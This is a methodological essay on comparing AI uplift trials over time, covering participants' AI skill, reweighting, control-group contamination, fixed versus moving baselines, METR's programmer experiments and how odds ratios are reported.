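Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep the models available, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to their number. It has made one exception so far and has not promised others. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, remains available to paying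 users of its app and, on request, through the API.

Stored weights would let Anthropic bring back an old model, but recreating the AI that participants used in an old trial would also require the system instructions, filters and tools of the time. Anthropic's promise to store weights applies to models it released publicly or used significantly inside the company. It may not cover the versions that matter most for safety studies, such as an early helpful-only snapshot made for testing.

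## How participants and their skill with AI change

Even if a provider kept an old model available with the same filters and tools, a second trial could find a different uplift because the participants would differ. Past trials have recruited different kinds of people, including biologists with PhDs, law students, employees of a national laboratory and workers from online panels. The same kind of people also become better at using AI over time. A law student recruited in 2026 has probably used chatbots much more than one recruited in 2023.

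Expert L, who works for an AI company, told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after "six months to learn about GenAI." Expert D warned that even if a team brought back the same group six months later, the participants would be more familiar with language models. Neither expert gave figures.

Expert L's beginner is new to AI, whereas the "novices" in most biosecurity trials are new to biology and can include programmers who use AI all day. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* predicts that participants' AI skill and subject knowledge will influence the effect of an AI more than any of their other traits, so a study has to describe both.

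Changes in who uses AI can hide improvements in individual skill. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) analysed a million conversations with its Claude models from February 2026. Users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each extra year since they had signed up. Yet the average on Claude's consumer app fell from 12.2 years of schooling in November to 11.9 in February, while more casual users were joining. A team that recruited "Claude users" in both months could have had a less practised sample the second time, even if every existing user had improved.

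### How much skill seems to matter

Two trials with doctors found very different uplifts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first, by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases using conventional digital resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so the doctors with access to it missed much of what it could do. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation.

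In the second trial, in Pakistan, all the doctors learned to use AI first. According to LUMS, the university whose researchers helped run the trial, 58 doctors completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise the AI's mistakes. Those who then used GPT-4o scored a mean of 71%, against 43% for those who used conventional online resources. The uplift was 28 percentage points, compared with 2 in the first trial.

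It is unclear how much of the other 26 points came from the training, because the second trial had no untrained doctors to compare with the trained ones. It also used a newer model and different doctors, and its control group scored 43%, compared with 74% in the first trial, which left far more room for improvement.

Beginners in biology also seem to leave some of a model's ability unused. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Hong and colleagues found that their participants varied widely in how much they used AI in the laboratory, and suspect that effective use takes more prompting skill than those participants had.

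The gap between how well a model performs alone and how well a person performs with it gives a rough idea of how much help people fail to get from the model. It doesn't show how much more help they would get with practice. A biology novice may reject a correct answer because she knows too little biology to recognise it, and more experience with chatbots might not change that.

### Running old prompts on a new model

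An experiment that Jahani and colleagues ran in December 2023 shows how researchers can separate a better model's contribution from that of its users. The 1,893 online participants they analysed each had 25 minutes to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. The team randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts, without telling them which. Everyone earned $4, and the best-performing fifth got another $8. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures, the team generated ten from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target.

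DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 was 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Participants with DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this gap widened as they made more attempts. The team assigned the models at random, so the longer prompts were a response to the model.

Several weeks later, the team ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 groups on both models. It reran prompts even on the model they were written for, so that any update since December would affect all the results equally. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 raised their score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain, which the team credits to the model. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored another 0.0079 higher on that model, which is the contribution of users' adaptation.

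Adaptation's contribution is much less certain than the model's contribution. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% margin of roughly ±0.007, so adaptation could account for a small part of the gain or most of it. Still, the estimate suggests that a team could miss much of the improvement if it tests a new model on people who keep their old habits.

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how skill and model quality interact. If users put in the amount of effort that suits them best, the quality of the result is

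$$Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ is the user's skill and $k$ is the cost of effort. With $k$ at 0.1, upgrading the model from 0.5 to 1 raises the quality from 0.6 to 0.8 for a user with a skill of 0.5, and from 0.8 to 0.9 for a user with a skill of 1. The less skilled user gains twice as much, and the gap between the two users halves.

As predicted, weaker performers in the experiment gained more from DALL-E 3. The team ranked people by their scores in the task itself, which is a weaker test than ranking them beforehand. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Expert L's remark, which compares having AI with not having it, while the experiment compares two AI models. Beginners might gain little from their first AI but a lot from its successor. Researchers therefore can't assume that the gap in uplift between beginners and experienced users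 will stay the same from one model to the next.

Features meant to make up for a lack of skill can also backfire. When GPT-4 rewrote participants' prompts, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58%. GPT-4 often added details participants hadn't asked for, or subtly changed what they meant.

The experiment covered one upgrade of one kind of AI and less than half an hour of learning. Its method would be hard to use in most uplift studies. The image generators kept no memory of earlier prompts, so the team could run each prompt separately on either model. In a conversation, a user's second message responds to the model's first answer, so it may make no sense if sent to a different model. Researchers also can't rerun the hours a participant spent at a laboratory bench.

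### What months of use are worth

Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations provides some of the best recent evidence on longer experience with AI. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. Part of this gap came from the tasks they chose, since it fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. It was about 4 points when the analysis also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country.

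The longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work, and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. This fits the idea that people learn by using AI, but Anthropic compared different people at one point in time and didn't track how anyone changed. Early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before February. Anthropic also used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded.

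Time since signing up is also a crude measure of AI skill. Someone who joined Claude last week may have used ChatGPT for three years. If many of the newer users had experience with other AI tools, the true value of experience would be larger than 3 to 5 points.

More importantly for uplift studies, these figures have no control group. If experienced users would also do 4 points better without AI, perhaps because they know more about their work, their uplift would be no higher than anyone else's. The data are a reason to measure AI skill in every trial, but researchers can't use them to correct the results of trials that didn't measure it.

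### Measuring skill before the trial

The simplest remedy is to measure AI skill during recruitment. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends asking participants about their past use of AI tools and their attitudes towards them, and giving them a practice task, before random assignment. The trial itself may influence answers collected later. For example, Jahani and colleagues asked participants after the task to rate their own proficiency with generative AI, and people who had just used the better model might have rated themselves higher.

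Researchers can measure people's skill with AI and admit only those at a certain level to a trial. A later trial can recruit to the same standard, but the results only show how much the AI helps people at that level.

They can also admit everyone and randomize within skill levels, called stratification. If 20 of 100 participants are experienced with AI and researchers divide all 100 at random into two groups of 50, the experienced people will split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about one time in five, giving one group an advantage from the start. If they instead randomize the 20 and the 80 separately, each group gets 10 experienced people and 40 beginners. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends stratification for trials with fewer than 500 people.

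Stratifying by skill makes the comparison within a trial more reliable and guarantees that each skill level has both a treatment group and a control group. It doesn't make two trials comparable, because each trial's average still depends on its own mix of people. Comparing trials requires the uplift at each skill level, which takes many more participants to estimate. An uplift estimated from half the sample has twice the variance, and subtracting one half's uplift from the other's doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference between beginners and experienced users that is as large as the overall uplift therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall uplift itself, or more than six times as many if only 20% of participants are experienced.

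### Training everyone first

Researchers can also train all participants before the trial. This reduces the differences between them and moves the result towards what skilled users could achieve. It suits safety teams that want to know how people would perform after years of practice, but it makes the result a worse guide to what people can do with the model today.

The amount of training varies between studies, and so does its effect. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training before their eight-week trial and recommend more in future studies. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration for the trial in Pakistan, specified at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating answers. Even the 20 hours that LUMS reports is little compared with several years of daily use, so a trial with trained beginners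 may still underestimate what skilled users could do.

Both groups need the same training. If only the treatment group gets it, the measured uplift includes the effects of both the AI and the training, which might also teach people something about the task. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against bundling extra training with AI access for this reason.

To find out how much the training adds to uplift, a team would need four groups: trained and untrained people, each with and without the AI. The training's contribution would be the trained people's uplift minus the untrained people's. This difference would also give some idea of how far uplift might rise as the public gets better at using AI.

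Participants in different trials may differ in AI skill even if they all take the same course beforehand. Jahani and colleagues note that prompts that suit one version of a model may do worse with the next, so a course written for an old model may leave people badly prepared for a new one. If the team updates the course, both the training and the model will differ between trials.

### Reweighting the results

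If two finished studies measured AI skill in the same way, researchers can adjust for differences in their participants' skill. They calculate the uplift at each skill level, then average those figures using the same mix of skill levels for both studies. Paskov and colleagues list this method, called reweighting, as one way to correct a single study for uneven groups or dropouts, but it also works between studies.

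Suppose an AI adds 5 percentage points to beginners' success rate and 25 points to experienced users'. A team whose sample is 20% experienced users would measure an average gain of about 9 points, while a team testing the same model on a sample with 70% experienced users would measure about 19.

| | Beginners | Experienced users | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 80% of sample, 5 points | 20% of sample, 25 points | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points |
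| Second study | 30% of sample, 5 points | 70% of sample, 25 points | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 25 = 19 points |
| Second study with the first study's mix | counted as 80%, 5 points | counted as 20%, 25 points | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points |

The published uplift rises from 9 points to 19, although both studies tested the same model. Reweighting the second study's results to match the first study's mix of participants gives 9 points again, so the whole increase came from who took part.

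If the second study had tested a newer model that raised beginners' uplift to 8 points, it would have reported an overall uplift of 19.9 points. With the first study's mix of participants, the new model's uplift would be 11.4 points, 2.4 more than the old model's 9. With the second study's mix, the old model's uplift would be 19 points, so the improvement would be only 0.9. Each improvement is correct for its own population, so researchers should choose the mix before they see the results. They can credit the improvement to the new model only if the control condition and the task also stayed the same.

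Reweighting is useful for comparing models, but the public's current mix of experience is better for estimating current risk or benefit. If 70% of the public has become experienced with AI, the model's uplift in practice is 19 points, while the reweighted figure of 9 points estimates its uplift for the earlier, less experienced public.

Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. In the example, each beginner in the second study counts as 2.67 people and each experienced user as 0.29. If results vary equally in both groups, a weighted sample of 100 people gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 46 people with the right mix.

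Reweighting also depends on what researchers publish. Comparing two studies requires the uplift and the number of participants at each skill level, not just a single average. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who compare a model with people to describe who those people were and how they were recruited, which would help but isn't enough on its own.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if a label such as "experienced" means the same thing in both studies. Suppose both teams in the example apply it to anyone who has used a chatbot for six months. At the time of the first study, only enthusiasts qualify, and they gain 25 points. By the second, half of the people who qualify are casual users, who gain only 5 points, like beginners, so the average uplift for "experienced" people is 15 points. The second study's raw result is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15, or 12 points, and reweighting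 changes it to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 points. Uplift then appears to fall from 9 points to 7, although neither the model nor the uplift of enthusiasts and casual users has changed.

Changes in participants' skill can also make models seem to have improved more than they have. People who call themselves beginners in 2026 may know more about AI than the beginners of 2023 did, and their higher uplift would then look like an improvement in the model.

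A practical test of AI skill would be better than a label, but if participants take it with the latest model, the same person may score higher each year because the model has improved. Researchers could keep using an old model for the test, as long as it remains available, but people who learned on newer systems may have little practice with it. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that a measure valid in one condition may not be equivalent in another, and that researchers have to test whether it is. For AI skill, this would mean checking that equally skilled people get the same score in different years.

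Reweighting fails when one study has nobody from a group that matters. If everyone in the second study were experienced, there would be no beginners to count more heavily. The uplift for the first study's mix would be 0.8 times the beginners' unknown uplift, plus 5 points from the experienced users. If beginners could gain anything from 0 to 25 points, the total could be anywhere from 5 to 25. Using the first study's 5-point figure for beginners would give 9 points, but that assumes the new model helps beginners no more than the old one did, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

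Studies often lack whole groups of people. Trials of laboratory novices exclude people with laboratory experience by design, and some software developers now refuse to join studies where they might have to work without AI. Having very few people from a group causes a similar problem. If a sample of 60 includes only 3 beginners, reweighting it to be 80% beginners makes each of them count as 16 people, so one person's bad day could change the result.

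Finally, reweighting corrects only for traits that both studies measured. Two samples with the same AI skill can still differ in subject knowledge, motivation or language. Researchers can adjust for several traits at once, but the groups soon become tiny. Three levels of AI skill and three of subject knowledge make nine combinations, and each needs people with and without the AI, for 18 groups in total. Paskov and colleagues found a median trial size of 110 people, which would leave about six in each group.

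## How the comparison group changes

Two trials that test the same model on equally skilled people can still report different uplifts if their control groups had different help. A drug trial can use the same placebo every year, but many uplift studies give their control groups ordinary internet access, which keeps changing. Some control participants also use AI after agreeing not to, and more people now refuse to join a study that might require them to work without it.

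### When ordinary tools include AI

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed described very different control conditions. Some studies allowed only basic internet search or software without AI, while others let the control group consult human experts. Expert P pointed out that a control group always has some technology. Before programmers had the AI assistant Copilot, their editors could already complete words and lines of code. A trial of Copilot therefore measures its advantage over those older features.

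A rule for the control condition can allow more AI help each year even if its wording stays the same. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) banned generative AI on some tasks in their trial of AI coding tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The ban covered autocomplete that used a language model, but they still allowed search engines, some of which use AI. A team that copied this rule today would let people in the control condition read the AI-written answers that many search engines now show above their links.

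Suppose 20% of a control group and 40% of an AI group complete a task. Then the search engine that both groups use starts answering questions with AI. The control group's success rate rises to 30%, but the AI group's rises only to 41% because that group already had a better AI. Uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 11, although the model under test is the same.

The rest of the web changes too. A few participants in the biology study that Zhang describes found questions from two of its tests posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on one test early. Participants could find few of the questions from the other test, and the team asked them not to look at the answers. Pages like these could raise the control group's score in any later study that uses the same questions.

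Researchers can block AI websites and turn off AI answers in search, which keeps the control condition more stable across studies. But fewer people now work without AI, so the result is a weaker measure of what the AI being tested adds to their normal work. If researchers instead allow whatever tools people normally use, the comparison is realistic at the time of the trial but soon becomes outdated.

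### Fixed and moving reference baselines

Which control group is better depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. The same is true of the reference baseline for comparing studies, which need not match any one study's control group. This baseline can be fixed at a past date, for example by using the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, or it can move, so that each new model is compared with the tools people have when it comes out.

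Suppose 10% of beginners succeed at a dangerous task using 2021 tools, and each of four successive models raises that rate by 8 percentage points. Each model becomes one of everyone's ordinary tools before the next is released.

| | Success rate | Uplift over a moving baseline | Uplift over the 2021 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | | |
| First model | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
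| Second model | 26% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third model | 34% | 8 points | 24 points |
| Fourth model | 42% | 8 points | 32 points |

A developer that requires extra safeguards at 15 points of uplift would never apply them if it used the moving baseline, even though beginners' success rate has more than quadrupled. With the 2021 baseline, it would apply them from the second model on. Expert D called this the "boiling frog" problem: each comparison is accurate, but the baseline has risen so gradually that nobody notices the total change.

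The fixed baseline suits decisions about total risk, such as when a developer should tighten its security or how far a government should strengthen its defences against biological attacks. A moving baseline is better for deciding whether to add one more model. If attackers can already get the third model, releasing the fourth adds 8 points to what they can do, and withholding it would not remove the 24 points they already have. An employer deciding whether to pay for an upgrade also needs the 8-point figure.

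Moving baselines are easy to misuse in safety decisions, because every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what competitors already offer. Using a moving baseline also assumes that existing models will remain available. That is reasonable for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or add filters to it. An uplift limit of 15 points is therefore ambiguous until the developer specifies the baseline tools and the date.

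A trial with 80% power would need about 573 people per group to distinguish the fourth model from the third, but only about 26 per group to distinguish it from the tools of 2021.

Even with a fixed baseline, the people in the control group change over time. Researchers can take AI away from people in 2026, but those people are more used to working with it than people were in 2021. Becker and colleagues note that programmers who use AI for a long time may lose some of their ability to work without it. If this lowered the control group's success rate from 20% to 15% while the AI group's stayed at 40%, uplift would rise from 20 percentage points to 25 with no improvement in the AI. Reusing the control group's results from an old study avoids this problem but introduces every other difference between the two studies.

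Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest that each study state which technology or way of working the AI replaces, and that researchers adopt standard sets of control tools for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that the control group's software should look the same as the treatment group's, with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, a clumsy or unfamiliar interface could affect one group more than the other.

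A team with the resources for three groups can estimate both kinds of uplift in one trial. One group uses no AI, another uses the AI tools people currently use, and the third uses the new model. For the fourth model in the table, the team would find an uplift of about 8 points over current tools and, if people without AI still performed as they did in 2021, about 32 points over no AI.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

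Some participants in a control group may use tools that the study doesn't allow. Expert A expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, because a patient who doesn't get the drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere, whereas anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Contamination is the use of AI by control participants. Paskov and colleagues distinguish it from spillover, in which control participants don't use the AI themselves but pick up ideas from people who do, for example in a shared classroom or laboratory.

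*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful attempts to measure contamination. In an online experiment in late 2025, the researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. The treatment group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The researchers told everyone not to use outside sources, showed a warning to anyone who left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute.

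In the control group, 31% of participants left the page during the task. The team searched their answers for direct signs of AI use, such as emojis, bullet points or pieces of a chatbot conversation, and found them for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had sudden jumps in word count like those of people who used the assistant. The team estimated from this that 13% of the control group had used AI. That estimate could be too high if some people wrote a draft elsewhere and pasted it in. It could also be too low, because the team checked only people who had left the page and would have missed anyone who read answers off a phone.

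Some participants in the treatment group did not use the AI. Among participants with less education, 81% of the treatment group and 11% of the control group used AI, a difference of 70 percentage points. Among those with more education, the figures were 86% and 15%, a difference of 71 points.

Cruces and colleagues compared participants by assigned group, regardless of what they used. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of being offered the AI. The offer raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for more educated ones. The team notes that any AI use in the control group makes these conservative estimates of the effect relative to having no AI.

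Researchers can also estimate the effect of using the AI by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in AI use between the groups. For Cruces and colleagues' data, this gives about 1.77 standard deviations (1.242 / 0.70) for less educated participants and 1.17 (0.834 / 0.71) for more educated ones. The method assumes that the offer affected scores only by changing who used AI, and that any AI that control participants found on their own was as helpful as the assistant. The second assumption is less plausible when the trial tests a model much better than free chatbots.

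Contamination, meaning AI use by the control group, distorts comparisons over time if it becomes more common. Suppose using AI raises anyone's chance of success by 30 percentage points, and 90% of the treatment group uses it. If 10% of the control group also uses it, measured uplift is (0.9 − 0.1) × 30, or 24 points. If 40% of the control group uses it in the next trial, measured uplift falls to (0.9 − 0.4) × 30, or 15 points, and an equally good model looks much less useful.

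To correct for this, researchers need to know who used AI, which can be hard to find out. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that randomly assigned reviewers to different rules on AI use. It reports that reviewers didn't fully follow their rules and that the team couldn't measure compliance reliably. The results therefore show the effect of giving reviewers a rule, which may differ considerably from the effect of using AI.

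### Monitoring, pledges and amnesties

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested preventing contamination by lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, or scheduling the two groups at different times so that they don't meet. *Principles and Guidelines*, which describes contamination as likely in online studies, recommends screen recordings, activity logs or browser extensions to check what participants actually use. It also advises researchers to define compliance precisely, for instance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks.

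An easier measure is to ask participants not to use AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) proposes an explicit ban on AI tools at the start of a study and a pledge for participants to confirm. The paper warns that this can backfire, because a prominent ban may suggest that cheating is common and discourage honest participants.

Researchers often pay for good performance so that participants try as hard as they would in real life, but the pay also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Cruces and colleagues paid the best-scoring third of each group about $18 in gift cards and the worst-scoring third nothing. They ranked control participants only against one another, so anyone who secretly used AI was competing mostly with people who hadn't.

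Some teams offer an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. This can reveal cheating that monitoring may miss, but excluding people can introduce a selection effect. Consider a control group of 100 people in which 20 strong performers each have a 50% chance of success without AI and the other 80 each have a 12.5% chance. If nobody cheats, 20 people succeed on average. Suppose instead that 10 of the strong performers use AI and 9 of them succeed. The control group's expected success rate is then 24% if researchers keep the cheaters' data and about 17% if they exclude it, compared with 20% if nobody had cheated.

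- If the researchers keep everyone, 24 of the 100 succeed. With a 40% success rate in the AI group, uplift is 16 points.
- If they exclude the 10 who cheated, 15 of the remaining 90 succeed, or about 17%. Uplift is then about 23 points.

Neither calculation gives the correct uplift of 20 points. Excluding the participants who cheated overstates uplift because it removes strong performers from the comparison group but not from the AI group. Publishing both figures would at least show readers how much the choice changes the result. McCaslin and colleagues accept that researchers usually can't prevent every form of contamination, and ask them to report what they did about it.

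### METR's first experiment

Becker and colleagues at METR ran the trial that banned AI autocomplete but allowed search engines. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Every programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, and the comparison group consisted of tasks instead of people.

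The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Between February and June 2025, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens, and METR checked 54 recordings of tasks where AI was banned and found AI use in 3. At least one of these looked accidental.

Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. But by chance, those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the programmers' predictions, so METR adjusted for difficulty with the equation

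$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \, \mathrm{AI} + \delta \log \hat{T}$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $\hat{T}$ is the time the programmer predicted it would take without AI, and $\mathrm{AI}$ is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The term $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\delta$ captures how strongly actual times follow the predictions. The effect of AI on task time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. METR estimated that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

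The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The AI lacked undocumented knowledge that the programmers had, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The team cautions that these results don't mean AI slows down programmers in general.

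Becker and colleagues also considered whether people who relied heavily on AI might have declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but after the study one programmer told the team that having to work without AI would probably keep them from joining another one.

### The second experiment

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 to find out how the effect had changed. It had 57 programmers, 10 from the first experiment and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first experiment. By then, many programmers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a task with little supervision.

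| | Programmers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second experiment include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time. The change since the first experiment looks more convincing. Among the returning programmers, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a drop of 31%. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for this drop would be about 5% to 50%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

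The experiments also differed in who took part and which tasks they submitted. Mainly for this reason, METR (2026) describes its new data, in a February report, as only very weak evidence of how much the effect of AI has changed. More programmers refused to join or stay, saying that they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

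METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks programmers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, and that the lower pay probably contributed. It can't say how much, because the pay fell while the tools were improving. Only 10 of the 16 original programmers were in the second experiment, and they may have minded working without AI less than the other six did.

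Selection continued after METR assigned the tasks. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the tasks finished without AI will be shorter on average, and AI will appear to save less time than it does.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes without AI. With an agent, the programmer spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something else during the 50 minutes the agent needs. AI appears to have made the task take 50% longer if the programmer reports all 60 minutes, but 75% less time if they report only the 10 minutes they spent on it. Some participants told METR that this made it hard to report their time. Others said that AI had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted or the quality of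 the finished code, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

### How missing tasks hide an improvement

METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much time AI saves these programmers, because the missing people and tasks are the ones it expects AI to help most. Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The true average saving is 35%, but a study missing the second half would measure only 10%.

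If the programmer withholds 40% of the tasks that AI helps with most, the study gets 50 tasks with a 10% saving and 30 with a 60% saving. The measured average saving is then (50 × 10% + 30 × 60%) / 80, or about 29%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the researchers assign only the tasks that the programmer submits.

The bias gets worse if people withhold more tasks as AI improves. Suppose a new model saves 80% of the time on the second kind of task and still saves 10% on the first, which raises the true average saving to 45%. The programmer now finds it even more frustrating to work without AI and withholds 70% of the second kind. The study gets 50 tasks of the first kind and 15 of the second, so it measures a saving of (50 × 10% + 15 × 80%) / 65, or about 26%.

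| | Tasks of the second kind withheld | True saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| New model | 70% | 45% | 26% |

The true saving has risen by 10 points, while the measured saving has fallen by about 3. A team that compared the two studies would conclude that the new model was slightly worse.

METR's survey doesn't measure how large the bias was in its experiment. 30% to 50% of the programmers withheld some tasks, but each may have withheld only a few. METR says that selection seems to affect a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing programmers probably include the most active users of AI.

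The lower-bound argument also assumes that people can tell which tasks AI will help with. This is uncertain, since the programmers in the first experiment expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. An independent reanalysis of METR's published data offers some support for the assumption. In the second experiment, AI cut task time by an estimated 6% overall, 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. However, the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced larger differences, and gave no margins of error.

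In the same reanalysis, the analyst made a rough adjustment for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing. The missing tasks were given the larger effect found for tasks with high predicted savings, and the missing programmers were based on the participant whom AI helped most, whose estimated saving was 25%. These assumptions gave an overall saving of about 20%. This figure is better treated as an illustration than as a corrected result, because nobody has data on the missing tasks and the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect.

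Another independent reanalysis examined how far the results of METR's first experiment generalize. It treated the experiment as one of many that researchers could have run with different programmers and projects, and assumed that results would vary across these experiments about as much as they do across repeated trials in medicine or economics. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slowed programmers down on average across such experiments was between 66% and 79%. If results varied as much as they do in economics, the average effect could have been anything from a 55% reduction in task time to a 193% increase.

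On those assumptions, two trials could differ as much as METR's did without any improvement in AI. The range is probably too wide for the comparison with the 10 returning programmers, because they were the same people doing similar work. It also depends heavily on data from other studies, including only six collections of economics trials, because researchers can't estimate how much results vary between experiments from a single experiment. But it is still a reasonable basis for not treating the first result as a general fact about AI in early 2025 and measuring later progress against it.

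METR still thinks it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based largely on its conversations with participants. It is now changing the design of its study and looking at other methods, such as surveys. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects these estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first experiment had been about their speed, reported smaller gains than any other group it examined.

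## How tasks and scores change the size of the reported effect

In February 2026, two teams published studies of how much AI helps beginners in biology, and their results look very different. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. In the computer-based study that Zhang describes, beginners with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it. The two studies used many of the same models, but they set different tasks and scored them differently.

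| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and coding problems from eight tests |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields | 10 people mostly from the arts and social sciences, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program |
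| Models | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and others | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Main score | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy of the answers |

### What kind of number 4.16 is

According to Zhang, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment. Researchers could report that result in three ways:

- The absolute difference is 17 − 5, or 12 percentage points.
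- The ratio is 17 / 5, so beginners with AI were 3.4 times as accurate.
- The odds ratio compares the odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures. The odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053, without AI and 0.17 / 0.83, or 0.205, with it. Dividing the second by the first gives about 3.9.

In general, if $p_0$ is the control group's success rate and $p_1$ is the AI group's, the odds ratio is

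$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The published 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. The paper labels its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one for an odds ratio. Accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% would fit the paper's rounded figures and give an odds ratio of about 4.15. If 4.16 were a ratio of accuracies, the AI group's accuracy would be about 21%. Beginners with AI were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without it, not 4.16 times.

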